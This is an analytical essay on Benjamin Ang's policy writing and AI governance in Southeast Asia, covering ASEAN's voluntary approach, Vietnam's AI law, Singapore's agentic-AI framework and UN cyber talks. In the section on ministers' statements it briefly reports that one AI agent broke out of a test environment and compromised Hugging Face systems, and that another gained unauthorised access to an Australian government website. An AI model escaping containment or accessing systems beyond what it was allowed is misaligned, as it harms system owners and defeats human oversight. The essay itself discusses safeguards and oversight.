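In January 2025, Ang and Ben Chua, the chief executive of Cyber Youth Singapore, wrote *Technology Policy and the Future Role of Stakeholders*. They describe governments and technology companies as stuck in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side protects its short-term interest and both end up worse off. Their examples include Meta's standoff with Canada and the American attempt to ban TikTok. Small states are in a worse position than Canada, because the largest technology companies have more expertise and resources than many of them do.

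Ang and Chua recommend consulting more widely, especially with young people, who will live longest with the results. Their model is vTaiwan, an online platform where citizens, experts and officials in Taiwan discuss a proposed policy. The software shows where participants agree, which encourages them to revise proposals until most can accept them. Ang and Chua report that 80% of the 28 cases discussed led to "decisive government action and effective legislation".

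That figure comes from vTaiwan's own website. It must be rounded, since 80 per cent of 28 is 22.4, and Ang and Chua do not explain what counts as decisive or effective. It also doesn't show that the platform caused the action, because a government may consult on subjects where it already plans to act. The method still suits AI rules well, because officials often don't know how people use the technology. It would be less suitable for an ASEAN treaty, since vTaiwan had to persuade only one government and ASEAN would have to persuade all its members.

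### "Soft but Ethical"

Ang's clearest statement on binding rules is in "Soft but Ethical: The ASEAN Way to Data Protection and AI Governance", a policy paper by Trajano and Ang dated 21 August 2025. According to the abstract on the RSIS website, ASEAN relies on voluntary principles that promote trust, privacy and "human-centric innovation". Trajano and Ang say this approach gives regulators flexibility and helps national systems work together, including when data crosses borders.

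They also name three problems: member states' laws are fragmented, there are no enforceable safeguards, and concern about the misuse of AI is rising. They conclude that ASEAN "must balance innovation with binding safeguards" and regard data protection as central.

This goes further than Ang's earlier work. In 2018 he wanted ASEAN to adopt voluntary norms quickly, and in 2022 he and Tan explained why its governments benefit from vague law. The change does not necessarily contradict those views, because a small state can use vagueness about sovereignty to avoid accusing a powerful one, but vagueness about a lender's duties mostly helps the lender.

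Trajano and Ang do not specify in the abstract which safeguards should be binding, whom they should bind, or whether the duty should come from national laws or a treaty. Ang's profile lists a keynote to an OECD forum called "Regulating Technology for Digital Security", and he was the discussant at an RSIS webinar on whether national or international AI rules should come first. In March 2026, he attended a closed-door roundtable on Singapore's approach. The published notices and summaries don't record what he argued at any of these events.

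The paper's publisher, the Safer Internet Lab, is a joint initiative of the Indonesian think tank CSIS and Google Indonesia, according to Digital Watch's *Lightning Talk #7 Privacy Redefined* (2025). Google has an interest in how the region regulates AI, but the connection gives little reason to discount the paper's conclusion, because one would not expect a company to fund a call for binding safeguards.

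A month later Trajano published a longer argument under her name alone. In *Charting ASEAN's Path to AI Governance* (Trajano 2025), she proposes that members move to binding rules once they have enough technical and administrative capacity, and that Singapore go first. She thinks Singapore risks setting a bad example if it doesn't. The joint abstract does not commit Ang to this sequence or to Singapore's leading role.

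Trajano supports her argument with the incorrect claim that the ASEAN Digital Masterplan 2025, published in 2021, does not mention AI. ASEAN's Guide cites an action in the Masterplan that calls for regional guidance on AI governance and ethics. ASEAN had therefore planned this guidance, but took about three years to deliver it.

### The arguments for staying voluntary

Unequal capacity is the best argument for soft law. When Trajano wrote, Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos had no national AI strategy or dedicated agency. A state cannot enforce an AI law without inspectors who can examine a model and judges who can follow the evidence. Signing a binding agreement would not train any inspectors, although Modern Diplomacy cites the same inequality to argue that ASEAN needs such an agreement to close the gap.

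Still, this argument applies only to complicated laws. A rule that political campaigns must label AI-generated video is easier to enforce than most of the Guide is to follow. An election official can see whether a video has a label, while testing a model for bias takes statisticians and good data.

Another argument against binding rules is that ASEAN has no parliament to legislate for its members and works by consensus, so any treaty would contain only what the least willing government accepts. But members can make binding agreements without a regional parliament, as they did in 2002 with one on cross-border smoke from forest fires. Indonesia, the source of much of the smoke, did not ratify it until 2014, and severe haze returned the following year. An AI treaty is therefore possible, but, as with the haze agreement, the country whose participation matters most might be the last to join.

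Governments also worry that strict rules would drive investors elsewhere. Trajano argues that clear laws would instead make the region look trustworthy and attract investment, but she gives no figures. Data protection may be the nearest test, since Singapore has had a binding law since 2012 and still leads ASEAN in the AI readiness rankings that Modern Diplomacy cites. That one law did not seriously harm a rich country with good courts and infrastructure, but a poorer state competing on cost may have more to fear.

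In May 2024, Singapore's president, Tharman Shanmugaratnam, argued more broadly that general principles are not enough, that rules for every sector and region are extraordinarily hard to agree on, and that some countries will always take advantage of others' restraint (Istana, *Transcript of Speech by President at the Asia Tech X Singapore*). He therefore wanted to regulate AI sector by sector. His argument is a good objection to a single law for all AI, but rules for a single sector can also be binding.

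Tech for Good Institute's *Tech Governance in Southeast Asia* (2026) reports that participants at the March 2026 roundtable worried that AI laws are hard to scope, can overreach and go out of date quickly. Legislators can keep a law current by putting the duty in the statute and letting a regulator update the technical details. Overreach is harder to prevent. A government with the power to punish the "misuse" of AI can also use that power against its critics, and Trajano lists censorship among Myanmar's problems. This is a reason to put narrow duties on companies and let courts review how officials apply them.

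### The arguments for binding rules

Voluntary rules are weak mainly because the companies most likely to cause harm are the least likely to follow them. A bank that follows the Guide may spend money testing its loan model, while a rival that skips the tests can use the savings to compete on price. A binding rule that required testing would remove the rival's advantage.

The problem is worse across borders. Hazremi Hamid, who works on AI governance at the ASEAN Secretariat, warns in GovInsider's *Can ASEAN unify its AI governance?* that companies and even states can "exploit the weakest regulatory environments". Only eight ASEAN members have data protection laws. If a lending app operating from a country without one collects the contacts and photographs of borrowers in Manila, the Philippine regulator has a law to enforce but may have nobody to fine and no counterpart in that country to contact.

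Binding rules would work mainly through the firms that fraudsters rely on. A person who makes a deepfake to defraud someone will ignore a law as readily as a guideline, but usually needs a bank account, a telephone number and a social media platform. The firms that supply these have offices, assets and licences to lose.

Defenders of soft law can also answer that it is only a first stage. Lowy Institute's *Which way ASEAN's AI governance approach* calls the voluntary approach a possible stopgap that gives members time to build capacity, but warns that they could meanwhile drift towards European, American or Chinese models. Trajano's plan to wait for readiness doesn't include a way to measure it, so a government that dislikes regulation could always claim that it isn't ready yet.

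### Which safeguards could bind, and through what

Some ASEAN members had already written parts of its advice into law or were drafting laws to do so. The first three examples below come from Trajano and the last from GovInsider.

| Subject | ASEAN's advice to companies | Rules in member states, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Consider telling people when you use AI | The Philippines requires transparency about AI in elections |
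| Responsibility | Be accountable for your system's decisions | Indonesia holds operators liable unless someone can prove the user was negligent |
| High-risk uses | Assess the risk and choose a level of human involvement | Thailand's draft decree would require registration, prohibit some uses and penalise breaches |
| Personal data | Follow the law that applies to you | Eight members have data protection laws |

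No member had a general AI law when Trajano wrote, though Vietnam has since passed one. The table suggests that members can start without a general law. Data protection is the natural place to begin because most members already have a statute and a regulator, and Trajano and Ang's emphasis on it implies the same. Human review could come next. ASEAN considers it "reasonable" to let a person check a fully automated decision that may affect someone significantly, and a legislature could make that a right with one clause. Someone refused a loan could then insist that an employee look at the application.

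These duties would have to come from national laws, since regulators, courts and fines are national. A regional agreement, unlike a national law, could oblige each member to pass a minimum data protection law and to help other members investigate companies on its territory. The regulator in Manila would need that help. ASEAN's charter lets members carry out economic commitments at different speeds if they all agree, so Laos could have more time than Singapore. One option was to put these obligations in the digital economy agreement that ASEAN was negotiating in 2025.

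Reporting of serious incidents needs both a regional network and national law. Fulcrum's *Agentic AI on Social Media Platforms in Southeast Asia* proposes an ASEAN-wide reporting network even though binding rules on the European model are unlikely soon. Such a network would sensibly extend the information sharing that Ang and Faizal wanted among defence ministries. But if no national law requires companies to report, the reports will come mostly from those that choose to, and a company has little reason to volunteer its most embarrassing incidents.

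## Binding laws and stronger safeguards in 2026

Less than four months after Trajano and Ang called for binding safeguards, Vietnam became the first ASEAN member to pass a general law on AI. The National Assembly adopted it on 10 December 2025, and it took effect on 1 March 2026. The drafters took many concepts from the EU's AI Act, according to *New Law on Artificial Intelligence Takes Effect on 1 March 2026*, a briefing by the law firm Rajah & Tann. The law exempts systems used only for defence, security or encryption.

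### What Vietnam requires

The National Assembly of Vietnam's *Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) divides AI systems into three tiers.

| Tier | What belongs in it | Main duties | How officials check |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | Systems that could significantly damage life, health, rights, public interests or national security | Pass an assessment before use, manage risks and data, keep logs, let people intervene | Periodic inspections, and further ones on signs of a violation |
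| Medium risk | Systems that could confuse or manipulate people who don't realise they are dealing with AI | Tell users, label content, explain the system to officials on request | Reports, sample tests or independent assessments |
| Low risk | Everything else | Explain the system to officials if there are signs of a violation or harm to someone's rights | After an incident or complaint, or when safety requires it |

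Companies classify their own systems. For the upper two tiers, the provider (the firm that markets the system under its own name) must document its reasons and notify the Ministry of Science and Technology before launch. Officials can demand a new classification or suspend the system if they find the declaration dishonest.

Several duties make the kind of advice ASEAN gives legally binding. A business that uses AI to imitate a real person's face or voice must label the result. After a serious incident, the developer and provider must fix, suspend or recall the system and tell the authorities, though the law sets no deadline. A foreign firm that offers a high-risk system must have a legal contact in Vietnam. The regulator would then know whom to pursue over a lending app run from abroad, although the operator of a fraudulent app is unlikely to appoint a contact.

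The high-risk list is narrower than the definition suggests. It came into effect on 15 August 2026 and has 46 entries, 31 of them in transport, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Vietnam identifies high-risk AI systems across six sectors* (2026). The two banking entries cover high-value transactions that no person checks beforehand, and credit scoring and loan decisions without independent approval by a credit officer.

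The hypothetical lender with the uneven loan model would therefore need an assessment in Vietnam if the model decided alone. It could avoid the list by having an officer approve each decision. This is an improvement if the officer reads the applications, but an officer with hundreds a day may simply accept the model's recommendations. Inspectors would have to check how often officers disagree with the model.

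### Penalties and who pays

Violators face administrative sanctions, prosecution and claims for compensation, but the law gives no amounts. Fines are unenforceable without a separate decree, as Baker McKenzie's *Vietnam's draft AI law* explained when the bill still linked them to a company's revenue.

Vietnam Briefing's *Vietnam Decree 401* (2026) reports that fines of up to 200 million dong (about US$7,600) will apply to violations in the digital technology industry from 22 December 2026. It is unclear whether these fines cover breaches of the AI law, which replaced the AI provisions in the digital technology statute. A large company could treat a fine of that size as a minor cost, but it would find it much harder to ignore a business suspension of up to 24 months, which a draft of the decree also allowed, according to index.vn's *Draft regulation proposes maximum administrative fines of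 up to 200 million VND*.

The rule on compensation may matter more. If a high-risk system harms someone even though everyone followed the rules, the organisation using it must pay, except in cases like force majeure. It can recover the money from the developer only if their contract allows this. Victims therefore don't have to work out which company in the supply chain made the mistake. But a provincial hospital has little power to negotiate such a clause with a large foreign supplier, so it may end up paying for harm caused by the supplier's product.

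Most of this is still untested. Systems in use before the August list have until 1 March 2027 to comply, or 1 September 2027 in healthcare, education and finance. The law has not caused obvious capital flight. According to Vietnam Briefing, registered foreign investment rose 74% to US$54.85 billion in the first ten months of 2026. This is weak evidence about the effect of AI rules, because much of the money probably went to projects the rules barely affect, and the law also offers AI companies subsidies and computing vouchers.

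The danger of overreach is more immediate. Vietnam's AI law, in the government translation published as VGP's *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), prohibits falsified content that could seriously harm national security, public order or social safety. In November 2026, VietNamNet's *Vietnam bans AI-driven information manipulation that threatens public safety* (2026) described a similar ban in a new data security law. In a one-party state, officials can use such wording against a satirical video as easily as against a fraudulent one.

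### Ang's name on the case for Singapore to lead

Trajano first published the argument alone, but Ang is the first author of a later version in RSIS's annual review, *Future Issues and Technology 2025* (2025). Trajano and their colleague Ysa Marie Cayabyab edited the review, and Ang was its adviser. He therefore shares responsibility for her proposal that Singapore go first and other members follow once they are ready, and for the warning that Singapore would otherwise set a bad example. That warning is the most direct criticism of Singapore's AI policy published under his name.

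Ang and Trajano advised building capacity before legislating, but Vietnam legislated before Singapore, even though their article lists infrastructure gaps and fragmented governance among Vietnam's problems. Political will evidently mattered more than readiness. If Vietnam can't enforce its law, their advice will look better.

Ang and Trajano describe the other large members as still drafting in 2025:

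- **Thailand** had two texts, the decree on risky systems and a bill to promote AI innovation. Its officials later consulted on a combined approach that would leave sector regulators to decide which uses are high-risk.
- **Indonesia** was preparing a presidential regulation, with rules for health and education to follow. Under Indonesian law, such a regulation cannot create criminal penalties.
- **Malaysia** relied on voluntary guidelines and a new National AI Office. In late 2025 its digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, aimed to have an AI governance bill ready by June 2026.
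- **The Philippines** already required companies to register automated processing of personal data with its privacy regulator. Members of Congress had filed several competing AI bills. In 2024 the speaker of the House, Martin Romualdez, promised that the country would propose a legal framework for AI when it chaired ASEAN in 2026, but he resigned the speakership before then.

A regional treaty on the digital economy is further along than any regional law on AI. In October 2025, ASEAN's economic ministers announced that they had substantially concluded the Digital Economy Framework Agreement, which they planned to sign in 2026. Its negotiating framework covers data flows, payments, digital identity and cybersecurity, but puts AI under "cooperation on emerging topics". This suggests that the agreement will lead to talks between governments about AI rather than duties for companies. The data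 provisions could still help regulators pursue firms across borders, which fits Trajano and Ang's emphasis on data protection.

### Singapore's framework for AI agents

In January 2026, IMDA added to Singapore's soft law on AI by publishing its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI. Agentic AI systems plan and carry out tasks with little human direction, so they can mistakenly send money or delete files, whereas an ordinary chatbot's mistakes are limited to bad answers.

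Suppose a shop wants an agent to handle refunds. Under IMDA's framework, the shop would first limit what the agent can do, for example by letting it read orders but not staff records, and by capping the refunds it can make. The shop would then name the people responsible and decide when a person must approve an action, especially an irreversible one. It would test the whole process before launch, including how the agent uses its tools, and monitor the agent afterwards. Finally, it would tell customers that they are dealing with an agent and train staff to supervise it.

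Limits on access are the best part of this advice because an agent that cannot reach staff records cannot leak them, even when the supervisor is inattentive. Approval points are less reliable, and IMDA warns that people tend to trust a system that has performed well in the past. The shop has no legal duty to do any of this.

### The narrow laws that do bind

Singapore has been willing to legislate where it can define the harm precisely. A law passed in October 2024 bans realistic fake videos, images and audio of election candidates saying or doing things they did not. The ban applies from the day the election is called until polls close, and it includes fakes that flatter the candidate. A social media company that ignores an order to remove such content faces a fine of up to S$1 million. The law would not cover a fake of a retired leader discussing foreign policy between elections, the kind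 of case that worried Ang and Faizal.

Singapore's scam laws apply whether or not the criminal used AI. Since July 2025, police have been able to order banks to restrict the account of someone they believe is about to pay a fraudster, initially for up to 30 days. In September 2025, they used a separate law, the Online Criminal Harms Act, to order Meta to act against Facebook accounts that impersonated officials. Meta could be fined S$1 million if it did not comply.

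Ang's first AI publication of 2026, *Artificial Intelligence, Cybercrime, and the Reassessment of Security* (Trajano, Ang and Cayabyab, 2026), is compatible with this approach. It introduced a January bulletin that followed an exercise in which officials and companies rehearsed their response to AI-enabled attacks. Ang and his co-authors argue that AI has mainly made existing kinds of crime faster, larger and better organised, rather than creating new ones. Officials must often act before they know who is responsible for an attack, so they need to settle in advance who decides and when to escalate.

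Most of the essay summarises other people's articles, including one on Australia, which applies its existing criminal and online safety laws to AI instead of writing special statutes. Trajano and colleagues conclude that the emphasis is "not on abandoning existing frameworks, but on sharpening them". This is compatible with the call for binding AI rules because the two positions address different people. Fraud is already illegal with or without AI, so a new offence adds little, but a company that deploys a careless loan model may not be breaking any law.

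### What ministers said in September and October

Singapore's ministers sounded more worried after two incidents involving OpenAI's agents. One agent broke out of a test environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and another gained unauthorised access to an Australian government website with Medicare statistics. AsiaOne's *'Cannot wait for others to tell us'* (2026) reports that at least three members of parliament asked about the risks of such agents.

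On 17 September, Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development and information, compared the safeguards AI needs to those in aviation (CNA's *AI needs aviation-style safeguards to build trust as adoption grows* (2026)). Safeguards like aviation's would go further than Singapore has so far. Flying became safe partly because regulators certify aircraft, license pilots and require airlines to report serious incidents. Airlines cannot choose which of these rules apply to them, whereas companies can decide which parts of the Model AI Governance Framework are relevant to them.

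A week later, at a forum on business with China, Tan Kiat How, senior minister of state in the same ministry, said countries could agree on three subjects even if their laws differed (Lee, 2026, *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting*). He said governments should measure dangerous capabilities in comparable ways, agree on the capability level at which extra safeguards apply, and share information about serious failures. He wanted enough agreement "so that competition does not become recklessness".

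Incident reporting is probably the easiest of these to start with, since a government can share a report without giving up any technology. But if Singapore's companies have no general duty to report AI incidents, Tan Kiat How's proposal has the same weakness as the regional reporting network discussed in 2025. Agreeing on thresholds will be harder because a threshold could delay a leading company's product.

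In October the government moved a little closer to firmer rules. *Use AI to fight AI threats as part of Singapore’s multi-layered approach* (Chee, 2026) reports that Teo called for several layers of protection, including human oversight and clear limits on AI. Four days later, CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* (2026) reported that no unsupervised agent was known to have attacked a Singapore government agency. On 14 October IMDA announced measures including a guide to testing agents and an accreditation scheme for testing firms (AsiaOne, *'No single safeguard is sufficient'*, 2026). In November another minister, Jasmin Lau, told parliament that Singapore was developing safeguards and standards for agents with industry and foreign partners (AsiaOne, *'Who answers for AI agents?'*, 2026). Studying stronger safeguards goes further than the 2019 approach, but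 tests and standards are binding on a company only if a law or contract requires them.

CNA's *Benjamin Ang on Singapore's cyber strategy* (2026) is a television interview from 13 October about a new plan to hunt for threats and fix weaknesses before attackers strike, partly with AI tools. CNA's written summary describes the plan but attributes no opinion to Ang, so it is not evidence that he endorses the plan.

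### Ang on the UN's new mechanism

Ang was much more explicit about the UN. The General Assembly formally established the Global Mechanism on cybersecurity in December 2025, and an ambassador from El Salvador became its first chair (Digital Watch's *1st meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism*). In *Unpacking the Upcoming Global Mechanism on ICTs*, Tan and Ang (2026) expect progress to be "painfully incremental, if any", especially on norms and international law. They point out that states have used cyber operations in conflicts from Ukraine to Venezuela and Iran, and they see little sign that states will stop.

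Tan and Ang are more hopeful about training officials in countries with less expertise, and about practical measures that build trust, such as sharing national strategies. These modest aims suit a forum where any state can block an agreement.

Tan and Ang's main complaint is that a few governments keep companies, universities and campaign groups out of UN talks. The two took part in the previous talks as accredited outsiders and found that many states were absent during their short speaking slot. They propose a parallel forum where outsiders would work through technical and legal questions and send joint reports to the main meetings. Interested governments could attend, but none could veto a participant.

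EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT security* reports that governments vetoed more than half of the applicants in the new mechanism's first round, which supports Tan and Ang's diagnosis. It is less clear that a parallel forum would help. A government that refuses to hear a company in the room can also ignore its report, and a separate forum gives that government a convenient reason to keep outsiders out of the main talks. Still, delegations from small states often lack technical staff and might welcome a good report. RSIS would be an obvious participant, so Tan and Ang have some stake in the proposal.

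The commentary is about cybersecurity and mentions emerging technologies only in passing. Tan and Ang don't extend their argument to AI, though it is arguably stronger there, since a few companies know far more about the most capable models than nearly any government does.

### Routes open to a small state

**Technical standards** have given Singapore influence without requiring many resources. In 2023 IMDA and the American standards agency, NIST, published a mapping between AI Verify and NIST's risk framework, so companies can see where work done for one also counts for the other. Singapore gained recognition for its framework, though the United States did not have to change anything. Lee reports that the Monetary Authority of Singapore is now working with Ant International, Mastercard and Visa on common ways to identify trustworthy AI agents across payment networks. This could have more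 effect than a guideline, because a network can refuse payments from an agent that doesn't comply.

Shared testing gives a small state knowledge it could not easily get alone. Singapore's AI safety institute led a joint exercise, published in 2025, in which institutes from several countries tested models in ten languages, including Malay. They found that safeguards tended to be slightly weaker outside English. This finding is useful for Southeast Asia, where developers may otherwise assume that testing in English is enough. But the institutes used models with downloadable weights, so the exercise did not show whether a leading company would give Singapore early access to a closed model.

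In April 2025, more than 100 participants from eleven countries met in Singapore and agreed on a list of AI safety research problems. The resulting Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, released in May, covers three areas: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after deployment. Singapore was a good host because researchers from both American and Chinese institutions were willing to come. The participants could agree partly because the document is about research and contains no requests for governments or companies to stop doing anything.

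Singapore has won agreement at the UN more on procedure than on limits. Its ambassador, Burhan Gafoor, chaired the cybersecurity talks from 2021 to 2025 and got every state to accept the permanent mechanism despite the war in Ukraine. In September 2026, Singapore joined more than 20 countries at the General Assembly in a call, led by Finland and Norway, for control of frontier AI models. The call gives the issue more political weight, but it cannot oblige the United States or China to accept inspections.

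Britain opened another possible route on 30 November 2026, when the UK Prime Minister's Office announced plans for a "Manchester Compact" on human control of AI. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Britain plans to pursue it during its 2027 G20 presidency. Singapore's ministers have also asked for incident disclosure and independent checks. However, Singapore is not a G20 member and would need an invitation to join the discussions, which it has often received before.

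Ang has clearly endorsed regional training through centres in Singapore and Bangkok, and the UN route with his parallel forum added. In 2023 he and Sagun Trajano also asked the major powers to do joint research and create safety standards. This is similar in spirit to the Singapore Consensus, but neither of his 2026 publications discusses the Consensus or joint model testing. The route he and Trajano recommend most specifically to Singapore is to pass binding rules at home and let its neighbours align with them, but Singapore's ministers have so far taken the other routes.
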